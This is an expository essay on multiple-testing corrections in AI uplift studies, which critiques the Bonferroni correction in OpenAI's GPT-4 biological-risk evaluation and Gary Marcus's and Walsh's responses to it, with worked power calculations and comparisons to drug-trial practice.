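However, the FDA warns that a composite may mislead if its parts differ greatly in importance and the effect falls mainly on the least important. In the LIFE trial of the blood-pressure drug losartan, which Tamhane and Dmitrienko describe, the main outcome combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, and a later analysis showed that the benefit came mostly from fewer strokes. Researchers should therefore report the parts as well. They need no correction only to describe where the overall effect came from, but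 they do need one to claim an effect on a particular part.

### Small gains on many outcomes

A global test uses the results for all outcomes together to check whether there is any overall effect. O'Brien introduced two well-known versions in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984). In the rank-based version, researchers pool the two arms, rank all the participants on each outcome, add up each person's ranks, and compare these sums between arms with an ordinary t-test. Ranking allows the test to combine outcomes measured on different scales. In simulations, this version had relatively good power and kept false positives close to the intended level, and the paper recommended it for general use.

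A related version adds up the t-statistics. If the m outcomes have t-statistics t₁ to tₘ and the average correlation between pairs is r, the test statistic is

T = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₘ) ÷ √(m + m(m − 1)r).

The denominator is the standard deviation the sum would have if there were no effect. It grows with the correlation, since correlated outcomes partly repeat the same information.

Tamhane and Dmitrienko apply this to an osteoarthritis trial with 178 patients and two outcomes, pain and physical function. The t-statistics were 1.67 and 2.18 and the correlation was 0.36, so T = 3.85 ÷ √2.72 ≈ 2.33. The one-sided p-value is 0.011, which is significant at the trial's level of 0.025. The separate p-values were 0.049 for pain and 0.015 for physical function. Bonferroni would have required one of them to be below 0.0125, so it would have found no significant effect, and neither would Holm or Hochberg.

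With a Bonferroni correction, whether a study has any significant result depends only on its smallest p-value. If all 50 p-values in a study were 0.01, none would be significant, and the same would be true if one were 0.01 and the other 49 were 0.5. A global test that combines all the p-values would give very different results for these two studies.

Averaging reduces noise because good and bad luck on different tasks partly offset each other. If ten outcomes each have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, a participant's average over the ten has a standard deviation of √((1 + 9 × 0.3)/10) ≈ 0.61. A model that raises every outcome by 0.4 also raises the average by 0.4, which is 0.4 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.66 of the average's standard deviation. If the model instead raises one outcome by 1 and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average rises by only 0.1, or about 0.16 of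 its standard deviation.

With 25 people per arm and one-sided tests, the chance of finding something is therefore very different in the two cases:

| True effect of the model | Bonferroni: at least one of ten outcomes significant | One global test at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on all ten outcomes | 53% | 74% |
| 1.0 on one outcome, none on the other nine | 80% | 14% |

Even the 53% overstates how well Bonferroni performs. It has only about an 11% chance of detecting the gain of 0.4 on any given outcome, so the researchers would usually report no significant uplift on at least nine of the ten outcomes, even though the model had helped on all of them. A general-purpose assistant that makes people somewhat better at finding and organizing information might well produce gains spread across outcomes like this. A model that solves one specific problem would instead produce a gain concentrated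 in one outcome, which a global test would probably miss.

A global test also doesn't identify which outcomes improved. To find out, researchers can use a closed testing procedure, which declares an outcome significant only if the global test is significant for every combination of outcomes that includes it. With this procedure, the improvement in the osteoarthritis trial was significant for physical function but not for pain. If researchers can't predict whether gains will be broad or concentrated, they can use a hybrid test that Tamhane and Dmitrienko describe. It uses the smaller of the p-values from Bonferroni and the global test, then corrects for having tried both by resampling. The hybrid takes more computation but has good power for either pattern.

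## When a correction is called for

Whether a study needs a correction depends on what the researchers want to claim. They may want to say that the model gives uplift on at least one outcome, that it gives uplift on a particular outcome, or that it gives no meaningful uplift on any outcome. Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, distinguishes disjunction testing, where one significant result is enough, individual testing, where each result stands alone, and conjunction testing, where every result must be significant. Only disjunction testing calls for a stricter significance level. For a study with m outcomes, the rules are:

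| Claim | Result the researchers need | Level for each test | What extra outcomes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on at least one outcome | Any test is significant | α/m | Make uplift on each outcome harder to detect |
| Uplift on a particular outcome | That outcome's test is significant | α | Nothing |
| No meaningful uplift on any outcome | Every test shows uplift below a set limit | α | Make it harder to show that the model is safe |

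### Uplift on at least one outcome

Suppose a developer will restrict a model if it gives significant uplift on any of five tasks. The null hypothesis is that the model gives no uplift on any of them. One significant result is enough to reject it, so a model that gives no uplift has five chances to trigger the restriction by luck. The developer therefore has to correct for all five tests. The FDA applies the same reasoning to a burn treatment that would count as effective if it either closed wounds faster or reduced scarring.

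Statisticians call this a union-intersection test, after a method that S. N. Roy published in 1953. The null hypothesis is an intersection because it is true only if there is no uplift on any outcome, and the alternative is a union because it is true if there is uplift on at least one.

The researchers don't also have to raise the power of each test. They miss the uplift altogether only if every test misses it, and that can't be more likely than any given test missing it. If each test has 80% power at its corrected significance level, the study as a whole has at least 80% power. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) prove this in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, which sets out the rules Spotify uses for its online experiments.

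### Uplift on a particular outcome

Suppose instead that the researchers ask whether the model raises accuracy and, as a separate question, whether it raises completeness. If the model has no effect on accuracy, the accuracy test has a 5% chance of a false positive. That chance stays at 5% if they also test completeness, or 40 other outcomes, although the chance of at least one false positive somewhere in their report rises. John Tukey, a pioneer of multiple testing, gave a medical example in 1953. A doctor who treats one patient on the basis of a blood sugar test has no reason to care how many other patients' samples the laboratory tested that day.

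Rubin advises researchers not to worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking", but many seem to. In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) cites a review by García-Pérez of 109 articles in two psychology journals, all of which used corrections. In every article, the researchers interpreted their tests one by one, and none made the joint claim that would have justified correcting.

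One of Rubin's examples is an experiment on whether students learn more by mixing topics than by studying one at a time. The researchers ran two tests, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The p-value was 0.003 for how much students expected to learn and 0.048 for how much they learned, so they reported no significant difference in actual learning. If they wanted to judge each outcome separately, both results were significant at 0.05. If they wanted to know whether the study method affected either outcome, the first result was enough to conclude that it did. In another example, an author told Rubin that a peer reviewer had requested the correction.

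The rule protects researchers only if they chose the outcome before they saw the results. Suppose they test a model that gives no uplift on 50 independent outcomes, pick the outcome with the smallest p-value, and report uplift on it if that p-value is below 0.05. They report only one outcome, but any of the 50 could have fallen below the threshold by chance, so the probability of a false positive is again 92%.

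### No meaningful uplift on any outcome

A developer that wants to release a model would most like to claim that it gives no meaningful uplift on anything. A non-significant result on the usual test can't establish this, because the data may still be consistent with a large effect. Researchers must instead choose a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter, and take as their null hypothesis that the uplift is at least that large. They reject it if the observed uplift is significantly below the margin. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, because they use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set amount.

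With several outcomes, the null hypothesis is that the model gives meaningful uplift on at least one of them. This is the union of the null hypotheses for each outcome, and researchers can reject it only if the test on every outcome rules out meaningful uplift, so the procedure is called an intersection-union test. Berger (1982), in *Multiparameter hypothesis testing and acceptance sampling*, developed the theory for quality control, where a buyer accepts a product only if it meets every standard.

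Each test can use the full 0.05 significance level. If the model does give meaningful uplift on one of the tasks, the researchers can wrongly clear it only if it passes the test on that task, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other tests as well can only lower that probability.

Power needs correcting because every extra test is another chance for a harmless model to fail. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if ten independent tests have 80% power each, the chance of passing all ten is less than 11%. Their remedy is to apply Bonferroni's method to the chance of failing to clear a harmless model. Researchers who test five outcomes and accept a 20% chance of this error overall would allow each test a 4% chance, so each test would need 96% power.

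This takes more participants than most uplift studies have had. Suppose the margin is half a standard deviation and the model provides no uplift. To rule out uplift as large as the margin on one outcome with 80% power, researchers need 51 people per arm. To rule it out on all of five outcomes with at least 80% power overall, they need about 93 per arm, and for ten outcomes about 110. With 25 people per arm, they would almost never rule it out on all of five independent outcomes.

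The FDA refuses to let companies relax the significance level when a drug has to succeed on two outcomes, as a migraine drug might have to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. In *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, the economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) think this is needlessly strict, because a useless drug has only a 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0625% chance of passing two independent tests at 0.025. A company could test each outcome at about 0.158 and still hold that chance to 2.5%.

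Their calculation assumes that the drug fails on both outcomes. If it clearly works on one and does nothing for the other, the drug would pass the relaxed rule about 16% of the time. In an uplift study, the equivalent is a model that gives dangerous help on one task and none on the other. Researchers using the relaxed rule could clear that model up to 16% of the time, although the study is meant to catch such models.

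Spotify's rules combine the different claims in one decision. When the company tests a feature meant to increase music listening, it may also want to be sure that podcast listening doesn't fall. Music listening is then a "success metric" and podcast listening a "guardrail metric". The company releases a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test. With five metrics of each kind, Schultzberg and colleagues would test the success metrics at 0.01 and the guardrail metrics at 0.05, and give every test about 97% power.

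Spotify also tests all these metrics for significant deterioration. It corrects for the number of these tests, because any one of them could block a harmless change by chance. But a guardrail metric that shows no significant deterioration must still pass its non-inferiority test. A standard uplift study has an equivalent of the deterioration test but not of the non-inferiority test.

### The dispute over routine correction

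Some epidemiologists reject routine correction. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He says this conflicts with the premise of empirical science that nature follows regular laws, which observation can uncover. He would also rather scientists follow some leads that turn out to be wrong than miss important findings.

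Even if nature follows regular laws, chance is a plausible explanation for a difference seen in a small experiment. With 25 people per arm and a model that provides no uplift, the two arms' averages will differ by more than 0.28 standard deviations about a third of the time. Researchers who follow up every such difference will waste a lot of effort.

Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objects that the correction addresses a question few researchers have, and compares it to a doctor ordering 20 laboratory tests for a patient and learning only that some were abnormal. Frane replies that this describes a single overall test, not a set of corrected ones. Bonferroni limits the chance of any false positive even when some of the effects are real, so researchers can say which outcomes improved. Frane is right, but this shows only that researchers may make separate claims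 after correcting. It doesn't refute Rubin's view that they may make those claims without correcting.

Perneger also finds it absurd that the meaning of a result should depend on what else the researchers measured. A patient's low red-cell volume is still abnormal even if the doctor also ordered a platelet count. Defenders of correction can agree that the accuracy scores are equally good evidence however many other outcomes the researchers tested. They can still insist on a correction when the results are used to make decisions, because someone who acts on any significant result will make more mistakes as the number of tests grows.

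Perneger accepts that argument for a factory that checks a sample of light bulbs from each batch. If the inspectors took 20 samples and rejected the batch whenever any of them failed, they would throw away many good batches, and a Bonferroni correction would correct this. Neyman and Pearson designed their theory for repeated decisions like these, and Perneger objects to researchers using it to weigh the evidence from a single study. An uplift study may have to serve both purposes, because the developer must decide whether to release the model and outside readers want to know what it can do.

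The case for correction is strongest in confirmatory trials, where a company must prove that a drug works before selling it. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity in drug approval* (2018), which covers the principles behind European drug approval, identifies the problem as a higher probability of a false-positive decision. In *Adjusting for multiple testing*, Bender and Lange (2001) argue that confirmatory studies need a correction whenever several tests contribute to one final conclusion, and complain that medical researchers correct too rarely. Rubin largely agrees on this point, and also wants a correction when one success among many tests is enough to support the conclusion.

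The two camps disagree more about exploratory work. Bender and Lange see less use for correction there, because the tests often have no clear structure. Perneger, who opposes correction in most other cases, finds it acceptable when researchers search for associations without a prior hypothesis. *When to use the Bonferroni correction* (Armstrong, 2014), a survey of optometry journals, similarly advises researchers to consider the correction if they run many tests without planned hypotheses, if they want a single test of whether there is any effect at all, or if it is imperative to avoid a false positive. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the need to guard against chance findings depends on how researchers use an unplanned result. That need is much greater when they present the result as an established finding than when they present it as a lead for the next study.

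The case for correction in drug trials concerns claims that a drug works, and regulators are less strict about correction when they look for harm. The FDA's guidance covers safety outcomes only if the company plans formal hypothesis tests of them. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a presentation on Europe's draft guideline, calls correction "counterproductive" when researchers use multiple tests to flag potential risks. A developer that cites drug trials to justify its correction therefore has to explain why its study resembles a test of a drug's benefits more than a search for side effects.

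### Who decides what belongs to the family

To apply a correction, researchers have to decide which tests to count. Perneger asks whether they should include tests they ran but didn't publish, tests in other papers based on the same data, or every test they run in their careers, and says that no statistical theory provides the answer. Niehaus and colleagues consider the extreme case of correcting for every decision the FDA makes. The chance of at least one false positive among those decisions is close to 100%. If the agency corrected for all of them together, it would almost never approve a new treatment.

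The choice can easily decide the verdict of an uplift study. Suppose that with 25 people per arm, experts who use the model score 0.71 standard deviations higher for accuracy on one task. The one-sided p-value is 0.008. Whether this is significant under a Bonferroni correction depends on what the researchers put in the family:

| Tests in the family | Number | Corrected level | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
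| Experts' accuracy on this task | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Experts' accuracy on all five tasks | 5 | 0.01 | Yes |
| The same for experts and students | 10 | 0.005 | No |
| The same for accuracy and completeness | 20 | 0.0025 | No |
| The same for five measures | 50 | 0.001 | No |

A developer can therefore make a model look safer by measuring more outcomes. Suppose the model has a large effect of 0.8 on one outcome. If that is the only outcome tested, the developer has an 87% chance of declaring uplift. If the developer adds 49 independent outcomes that the model doesn't affect and applies a Bonferroni correction to all 50, the chance of declaring uplift on any of them falls to about 37%. This can happen even if the developer adds outcomes only to be thorough, because each one makes the significance threshold stricter for the others.

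The FDA suggests that drug companies limit the number of secondary outcomes, because after correction for multiple comparisons, each added outcome lowers the chance of demonstrating an effect on the others. Drug companies want to show an effect, so they have a reason to test fewer outcomes. An AI developer that hopes to find no uplift has a reason to test more, because the loss of power makes uplift harder to detect. The developer would no longer benefit from adding outcomes if it had to show that uplift was below a margin on every one, because each would be another test the model could fail.

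People who want to find uplift can also exploit the choice of family by making it smaller. Perneger predicted that if journals always demanded corrections, cynical researchers would publish their p-values one at a time. A team could similarly publish its expert and student results as two separate studies, which would halve the number of tests in each family.

Machine-learning researchers have documented the same problem in benchmark comparisons. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) studied algorithms that classify time series, an older kind of AI system than today's language models. They picked four algorithms to compare from published results for 23 algorithms on 108 datasets. They then added four of the other 19, tested every pair among the eight, and applied Holm's correction.

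There are 3,876 ways to choose the four additional algorithms. Across these choices, the researchers found four different patterns of significant differences among the original four algorithms, even though the scores of those four never changed. The most common pattern appeared with 1,876 of the choices and the rarest with 123. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues warn that someone could call a new algorithm "not significantly" worse than the best existing one just by adding enough other algorithms to the comparison. A developer that wants to report no significant uplift could similarly add enough outcomes to its study.

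Under Holm's method, the significance threshold for a result depends on how many of the other p-values are larger than its own. Adding a comparison with a tiny p-value leaves the threshold unchanged, while adding one with a large p-value tightens it. In an uplift study, a real effect is therefore hardest to detect when the added outcomes are ones the model does not affect.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues respond by dropping the correction. They report the size of the difference for each pair of algorithms along with an uncorrected p-value, so the result for one pair doesn't depend on which other algorithms are in the study. This suits readers who want to compare two particular algorithms, but it doesn't protect readers against false positives if they act on the best result in the whole table.

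Niehaus and colleagues answer more generally by starting from the decision. Evidence that a drug works in men doesn't justify approving it for women, so a trial with both groups informs two decisions rather than giving the drug two chances at one approval. An uplift team can likewise ask which results would lead the developer to restrict the model. If higher accuracy alone would be enough but faster work alone would not, a lucky result on speed can't cause a false alarm, so the speed test doesn't belong in the family.

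Whether a correction is needed still depends on a rule that somebody has to choose. Schultzberg and colleagues want experimenters to state exactly which results will lead to which decision, because otherwise they cannot control the risk of a wrong decision. An uplift team has to write down its rule before seeing the data, because anyone who knows the p-values can pick the family of tests that gives the conclusion they prefer.

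## The case against OpenAI's correction, premise by premise

In February 2024, soon after OpenAI published its study, Gary Marcus argued in his Substack newsletter that the company had analysed its data wrongly and that readers should be worried by the results. He accepted the experiment itself as a reasonable start. His argument against the Bonferroni correction has three premises and a conclusion:

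1. The study had one obvious question from the outset, which was whether the model makes people more accurate.
2. A Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who fish through many unrelated hypotheses, and OpenAI was not doing that.
3. A single test on all the accuracy scores together would have been statistically significant.
4. The correction therefore led OpenAI to under-report the risk.

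Marcus guessed that this was an honest mistake by someone inexperienced. He called it the opposite of p-hacking, because the analysts had made a result look weaker than it was.

### Accuracy as the main question

Much in OpenAI's report suggests that accuracy was the main measure. The headline finding and the first set of results are both about accuracy. The researchers counted high scores only for accuracy, in both the main text and the appendix. They also doubted their completeness scores, because a model's long answers might have inflated them.

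OpenAI never named a primary outcome. Its report introduces the five measures together, as ways to see whether GPT-4 improved performance, and mentions no pre-registration. Completeness was a serious alternative to accuracy, because OpenAI designed it to capture the tacit information a person needs to carry out the key steps. Someone who thought attackers mainly lacked practical know-how might have chosen it.

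Choosing total accuracy after seeing the results is therefore also a selection. Suppose the model gives no uplift, and an analyst picks whichever of total accuracy and total completeness looks better. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a false positive at the 0.05 level is about 9%. For the best of five independent measures, it is about 23%.

Marcus can reply that accuracy was an obvious choice, since most people asked to name one measure for this study would probably have named it. The average gains in accuracy and completeness were also positive in both cohorts, so an analyst who preferred completeness would have reached a similar estimate, at least for the experts. These are good reasons to think that the selection did little harm, but they don't establish what OpenAI would have chosen before it had the data.

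Even a plan would not have removed the need for a correction if it had listed several tests of equal standing. Many textbooks teach that planned tests need no correction, but *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) finds no scientific basis for this rule. Running two tests gives a useless model two chances to look dangerous, whether or not the tests were planned. But Frane, who defends corrections in most settings, doubts that any competent statistician would adjust the test of a primary outcome for descriptive follow-ups. He and Marcus agree on that point, and a dated protocol naming the primary outcome could have settled their difference over OpenAI's study.

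The lack of a plan also weakens OpenAI's correction. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, a guide for authors at a dental research journal, advises researchers to name only one primary outcome in the protocol and to specify any correction there too. Frane points out that if researchers planned no specific tests, it may be impossible to say how many they could have run, and then no correction is meaningful. OpenAI seems to have divided alpha by about 50, but its report gives no reason for choosing that number over five or ten.

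### What the Bonferroni correction is for

Marcus supports his second premise with a "recent review" that says researchers should not apply Bonferroni "routinely". The wording matches Armstrong's *When to use the Bonferroni correction*. That paper also found that some optometry researchers ignored multiple testing, while others corrected for it uncritically and gave no rationale. It gives three reasons to consider a correction, and Marcus describes only one of them, running many tests without planned hypotheses. Another is the need to avoid a false positive at all costs, which did not apply to OpenAI because it was more worried about false negatives.

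The premise is still too narrow. Frane traces such corrections to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested one in 1935 to account for multiple significance tests, whether or not anyone was fishing. Bonferroni is a poor fit for a real fishing expedition, because someone who tries things until one works may not know how many tests to correct for. OpenAI had a complete grid of measures, tasks and cohorts, so its tests were easy to count. The correction is also valid when the tests are correlated.

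Marcus could make a better argument, which is that the corrected tests were suited to finding out where GPT-4 helped, while he wanted to know whether it made people more accurate overall. Each test compared 25 people with 25 others on one measure and one task.

Even without a correction, an analyst can find significant uplift in participants' average scores but not on any single task. Suppose the group with the model scores 0.4 standard deviations higher on each of five tasks, and every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.3. With 25 people per arm, the one-sided p-value for each task is about 0.08, so none is significant at 0.05. Averaging over the five tasks reduces the standard deviation of participants' scores from 1 to about 0.66, so the same gain is about 0.6 standard deviations of the average, and its p-value is about 0.02.

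### The single pooled test

Marcus bases his third premise on OpenAI's own footnote, where OpenAI concedes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested nothing else. The footnote does not give the p-value, but its rough range can be inferred from the report. The p-value was presumably no higher than 0.05, because the difference was significant without a correction. If OpenAI corrected for about 50 tests, the p-value was also above 0.001, because the difference was not significant after the correction.

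This range doesn't fit well with a stronger claim that Marcus quotes from an academic friend, who predicted that an analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) would "almost certainly" show a "massively significant" effect. An ANCOVA compares the two arms after adjusting for other things the researchers know about each participant. It can detect smaller effects than a t-test if those things explain much of the variation in scores.

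Adjusting for cohort may improve the test modestly. If experts outscored students by 1.5 points, for example, and scores within each cohort had a standard deviation of 1.7, the adjustment would raise the test statistic by about a tenth. OpenAI also recorded how often people had used language models before, but found no effect on their accuracy, so adjusting for prior use would probably add little.

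The friend expected a massive effect because nine of the ten comparisons, five tasks in each of two cohorts, went the same way. But the direction of a difference doesn't indicate its size. The ten comparisons also aren't independent, because the same 50 people produced all five results in each cohort. If they were independent, like coin tosses, a useless model would have an 11 in 1,024 chance, or about 1%, of coming out ahead in at least nine. But if results on different tasks have a correlation of 0.5, a useless model is equally likely to come out ahead on any number of a cohort's five tasks, from zero to five. Three of the 36 equally likely combinations for the two cohorts have nine or more wins, so the probability rises to about 8%.

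Whether total accuracy counts as significant depends on how many other tests belong in its family. The table shows the p-value that each choice would require. It also shows how small the standard deviation of participants' average accuracy scores would have to be for the observed gain to pass a one-sided t-test, first for the experts' gain of 0.88 points and then for the pooled gain of about 0.57:

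| Tests in the family | What the family might contain | p-value needed | Experts: standard deviation below | Everyone: standard deviation below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total accuracy alone | 0.05 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 | Total accuracy and total completeness | 0.025 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | The total for each of the five measures | 0.01 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | Accuracy on each task in each cohort | 0.005 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
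| 50 | Every measure on every task in each cohort | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

OpenAI's report implies that the result passes at the top of the table and fails at the bottom. The rows in between matter most for judging Marcus's case, because a fair correction for choosing total accuracy afterwards would account for the other summary measures that someone might reasonably have chosen, perhaps two to ten of them. If the p-value was 0.004, the result passes with that correction, and Marcus is right whichever measure OpenAI would have picked. If it was 0.04, the result passes only if accuracy was the only candidate.

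### The missing p-value

Anyone with the data could work out the p-value for total accuracy, whether the footnote is about the experts or everyone, and whether the result would pass a two-sided test. OpenAI's report refers readers to raw data in its appendix and has a section for downloads. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how language models affect people's performance on harmful tasks, and mark OpenAI's as the only one with available data. But nobody seems to have published an independent reanalysis, so readers don't have these answers.

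Vaccaro and colleagues also calculate an uplift ratio of 1.15 for this study, meaning that people with the model performed 15% better on average than people without it. They don't state which scores they used. If they used the pooled accuracy scores, where the gain was 0.57 points, participants with only the internet averaged about 3.8 out of 10. These figures aren't enough to calculate the p-value, which also requires the spread of the scores.

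The same table records the result only as "not significant", although Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and corrected p-values because strict corrections can hide real risks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, are more careful in their table of earlier studies, which lists the result as "not sig. after correction". But their main text describes the same OpenAI evaluation as relying on qualitative judgements without control groups or randomization, while their table lists it as a randomized controlled trial.

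Marcus complained that OpenAI had reported neither the p-value nor the test it used, which he said a competent journal would not allow. The footnote still gives no p-value, but the current appendix names one-sided t-tests, the Bonferroni correction and the Mann-Whitney test. Either Marcus overlooked this passage or OpenAI added it later.

### Five tasks out of five

Marcus also noted that, on each of the five tasks, OpenAI counted more experts who scored at least 8 for accuracy with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%, and concluded that the result was significant "even by that crude measure".

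The coin flips in this comparison are independent, but the same participants did all five tasks. If the group with the model happened to include a few unusually capable experts, they would have raised its count on several tasks at once. With a correlation of 0.3 between results on different tasks, a group given a useless model would come out ahead on all five about 10% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this would happen one time in six. Ties lower the probability, because the group must be strictly ahead on every task, and ties are fairly common when only a few people reach the score. Without the individual results, we can't tell how close the true figure is to 3%.

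The figure of 1 in 32 is also one-sided. The chance that five fair coins all land the same way, heads or tails, is 1 in 16, which is above 0.05. OpenAI's t-tests were one-sided too, so Marcus was consistent with the study he was criticizing. But he applied the coin test only to the experts, after seeing that their results were the clearest.

### Four experts against one

The most striking figure in Marcus's article is that experts were four times more likely to succeed at the formulation task with GPT-4 than with the internet alone. Four people succeeded with GPT-4 and one without it, so the ratio would have been two if one more person in the control group had scored 8. The one-sided p-value is about 0.17. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 33, so the data are compatible with GPT-4 halving the experts' chances or increasing them many times.

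This was also one of five tasks the experts attempted. If the model were useless and the five tasks were independent, the chance of at least one task producing a p-value this low would be as high as 60%. The participants Marcus describes as succeeding scored at least 8, whereas OpenAI counted only a 10 as successful completion.

Marcus thought the cut-off of 8 was arbitrary and that cut-offs throw away information, since they treat a 7 the same as a 1. He accepted it for the sake of argument. His objection also applies to the two figures he took from it, and both are weaker evidence than the pooled test he recommended.

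### Whether the correction hid a risk

If total accuracy was the study's main question, OpenAI did lose a significant result to the correction. It is less clear whether the company therefore under-reported the risk. OpenAI published the average gains in its summary, wrote that GPT-4 may help experts find information, and included the footnote that Marcus used against it. Readers could work out what the correction had done from the whole report, but not from the headline or most of the press coverage.

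Frane would object to Marcus's remedy because he rejects the argument for skipping a correction to gain power. In his view, researchers should avoid missing real effects by recruiting enough people, and neglecting multiple testing adds to the number of published findings that others can't reproduce. If a large sample isn't feasible in early research, he recommends holding back from firm claims until a study with more power has confirmed the trend. Under that advice, OpenAI would have reported only that the experts' scores were 0.88 points higher and that the study was too small to settle the matter, without announcing a significant uplift or an upper limit on it.

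Marcus made a similar point about sample size, and doubted that a bigger study would leave any question about significance. This is plausible for the experts. If the standard deviation was 1.9 points, the same gain of 0.88 would have passed even the corrected level of 0.001 with about 90 people in each arm. The students' gain of 0.25 would have needed more than 300 per arm to pass at 0.05 without correction. Both calculations assume that a larger study would have found the same average gains, which is what is in doubt.

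He ended by calling for a larger study of experts with a single pre-registered test and no Bonferroni correction. This is the best proposal in the article because it would remove the objection that someone chose the measure after seeing the results. If the true gain is 0.88 points and the standard deviation is 1.9, about 60 experts per arm would give 80% power in a one-sided test at 0.05. If the true gain is half as large, the study would need about 230 per arm.

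OpenAI's account of its follow-up experiment in the *GPT-4o System Card* mentions neither a pre-registered outcome nor a significance test.

A significant result would not have settled how much risk there was, either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern, that people with the model perform at least five times as well as people without it. If the control participants in OpenAI's study averaged 3.8 out of 10, the group with the model would have had to average 19, which is impossible however dangerous the model was. Judging whether GPT-4's help was alarming would still have required some other standard, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had none.

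### Walsh's response

In March 2024, Walsh described the reaction to OpenAI's report as mixed and said the central objection was to the correction. He explained what difference the correction made but did not say whether OpenAI should have used it. He thought that OpenAI's study, like RAND's, raised larger questions, and that people should use both studies to design better research instead of treating them as definitive.

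Because participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, Walsh proposed that researchers also examine which steps people missed and why. This would help them detect distortions from the scoring that no choice of significance level can fix. If GPT-4 mostly helped people past an early step, a small amount of help could have produced a large gain in points. If it helped with later steps that participants never got credit for, the scores would have missed real uplift.

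Walsh also doubted that the findings would apply to other threats, because he understood OpenAI to have used a single scenario. However, according to OpenAI's report, each of the five tasks was built around a different process and biological agent. That still leaves only one task per stage, so a significant total would have been evidence about these five tasks, and other tasks at the same stages might have given larger or smaller gains.

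He also raised a concern about funding. If AI companies pay for their own studies, readers will suspect a conflict of interest, but outside researchers may not have access to unreleased models like the one OpenAI gave its experts. Marcus wanted peer review, and wrote that as a reviewer he would have sent the paper back for revision. A reviewer could have asked for the p-value and the reason for the correction, but it would have been too late to choose a primary outcome because the data were already in.

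### What a significant result would have shown

If OpenAI had named total accuracy in advance, tested it once and found a significant difference, it would have had good evidence that people with GPT-4 gave more accurate written answers, on average, than people without it. The participants worked alone for up to five hours, typically finishing in about three, and the experts used a version of the model that the public could not get.

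The averages alone would not have shown whether anyone had become dangerous. A gain of 0.88 points could mean that every expert did slightly better or that a few did much better. Marcus mainly feared the second, and argued that a single malicious expert who gets "over the hump" could cause a catastrophe. Studying that would require looking at the highest scorers, and OpenAI had too few of them to learn much.

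It is also uncertain how well the scores measured relevant expertise. GPT-4 raised students' scores to the level of the internet-only experts' on two of the five tasks, although the students' average gain across all five was only a quarter of a point. Unless the students gained much more on those two tasks, the experts can't have been far ahead of students without GPT-4. If a doctorate and laboratory experience added so little to a person's score, a higher score may not mean that someone is much closer to being able to carry out the work.

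Marcus pointed out that real attackers could work in groups, take far longer and learn from trial and error, so the experiment might understate how much a model could help them. But the experiment also left out obstacles that real attackers would face. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information a short internet search could find, and inferred from the rarity of bioterrorism that people were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise. Participants needed neither to complete the study, so even a very small p-value would have been evidence about what they could write down, not whether they could make a weapon.

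## One-sided and two-sided tests, and the choice of significance level

Researchers also have to decide whether to test for a difference in one or both directions, and which significance level to use before any correction. Both choices affect how large a gain must be to count as uplift. OpenAI used one-sided tests, so two-sided testing can't explain why it found no significant differences. However, researchers who follow the usual practice of other fields would use two-sided tests.

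### How the two tests differ

Both tests use the same statistic, t, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error. If the model makes no difference, t varies symmetrically around zero. The values of t that lead researchers to reject the null hypothesis are called the rejection region. With 25 people per arm and alpha at 0.05, the regions are:

- **One-sided test for uplift:** t of 1.68 or more, which happens by luck 5% of the time.
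- **Two-sided test:** t of 2.01 or more, or −2.01 or less, each of which happens by luck 2.5% of the time.

Researchers who use a two-sided test allocate half of alpha to the possibility that the model makes people perform worse, so they need a larger gain to declare uplift than they would with a one-sided test.

The same symmetry makes the two-sided p-value twice the one-sided p-value when the difference goes in the expected direction. The two-sided p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a t at least as far from zero as the observed one, on either side, and the two sides are equally likely. If a team in the earlier example observes an uplift of 1 point, t is about 1.77. The one-sided p-value is 0.042 and the two-sided p-value is 0.083, so only the one-sided test gives a significant result. If the people with the model had scored 1 point lower than those without it, the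 two-sided p-value would still be 0.083, but the one-sided p-value would be 0.958.

In that example, where the true uplift is also 1 point, the one-sided test has 54% power. The two-sided test has 41% power because it requires an observed difference of 2.01 × 0.57 ≈ 1.14 points, which is larger than the true uplift.

Liang, Preacher and colleagues (2025), in *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test*, derive a formula for converting one kind of power to the other:

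one-sided power ≈ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − Φ⁻¹(α/2) + Φ⁻¹(two-sided power)).

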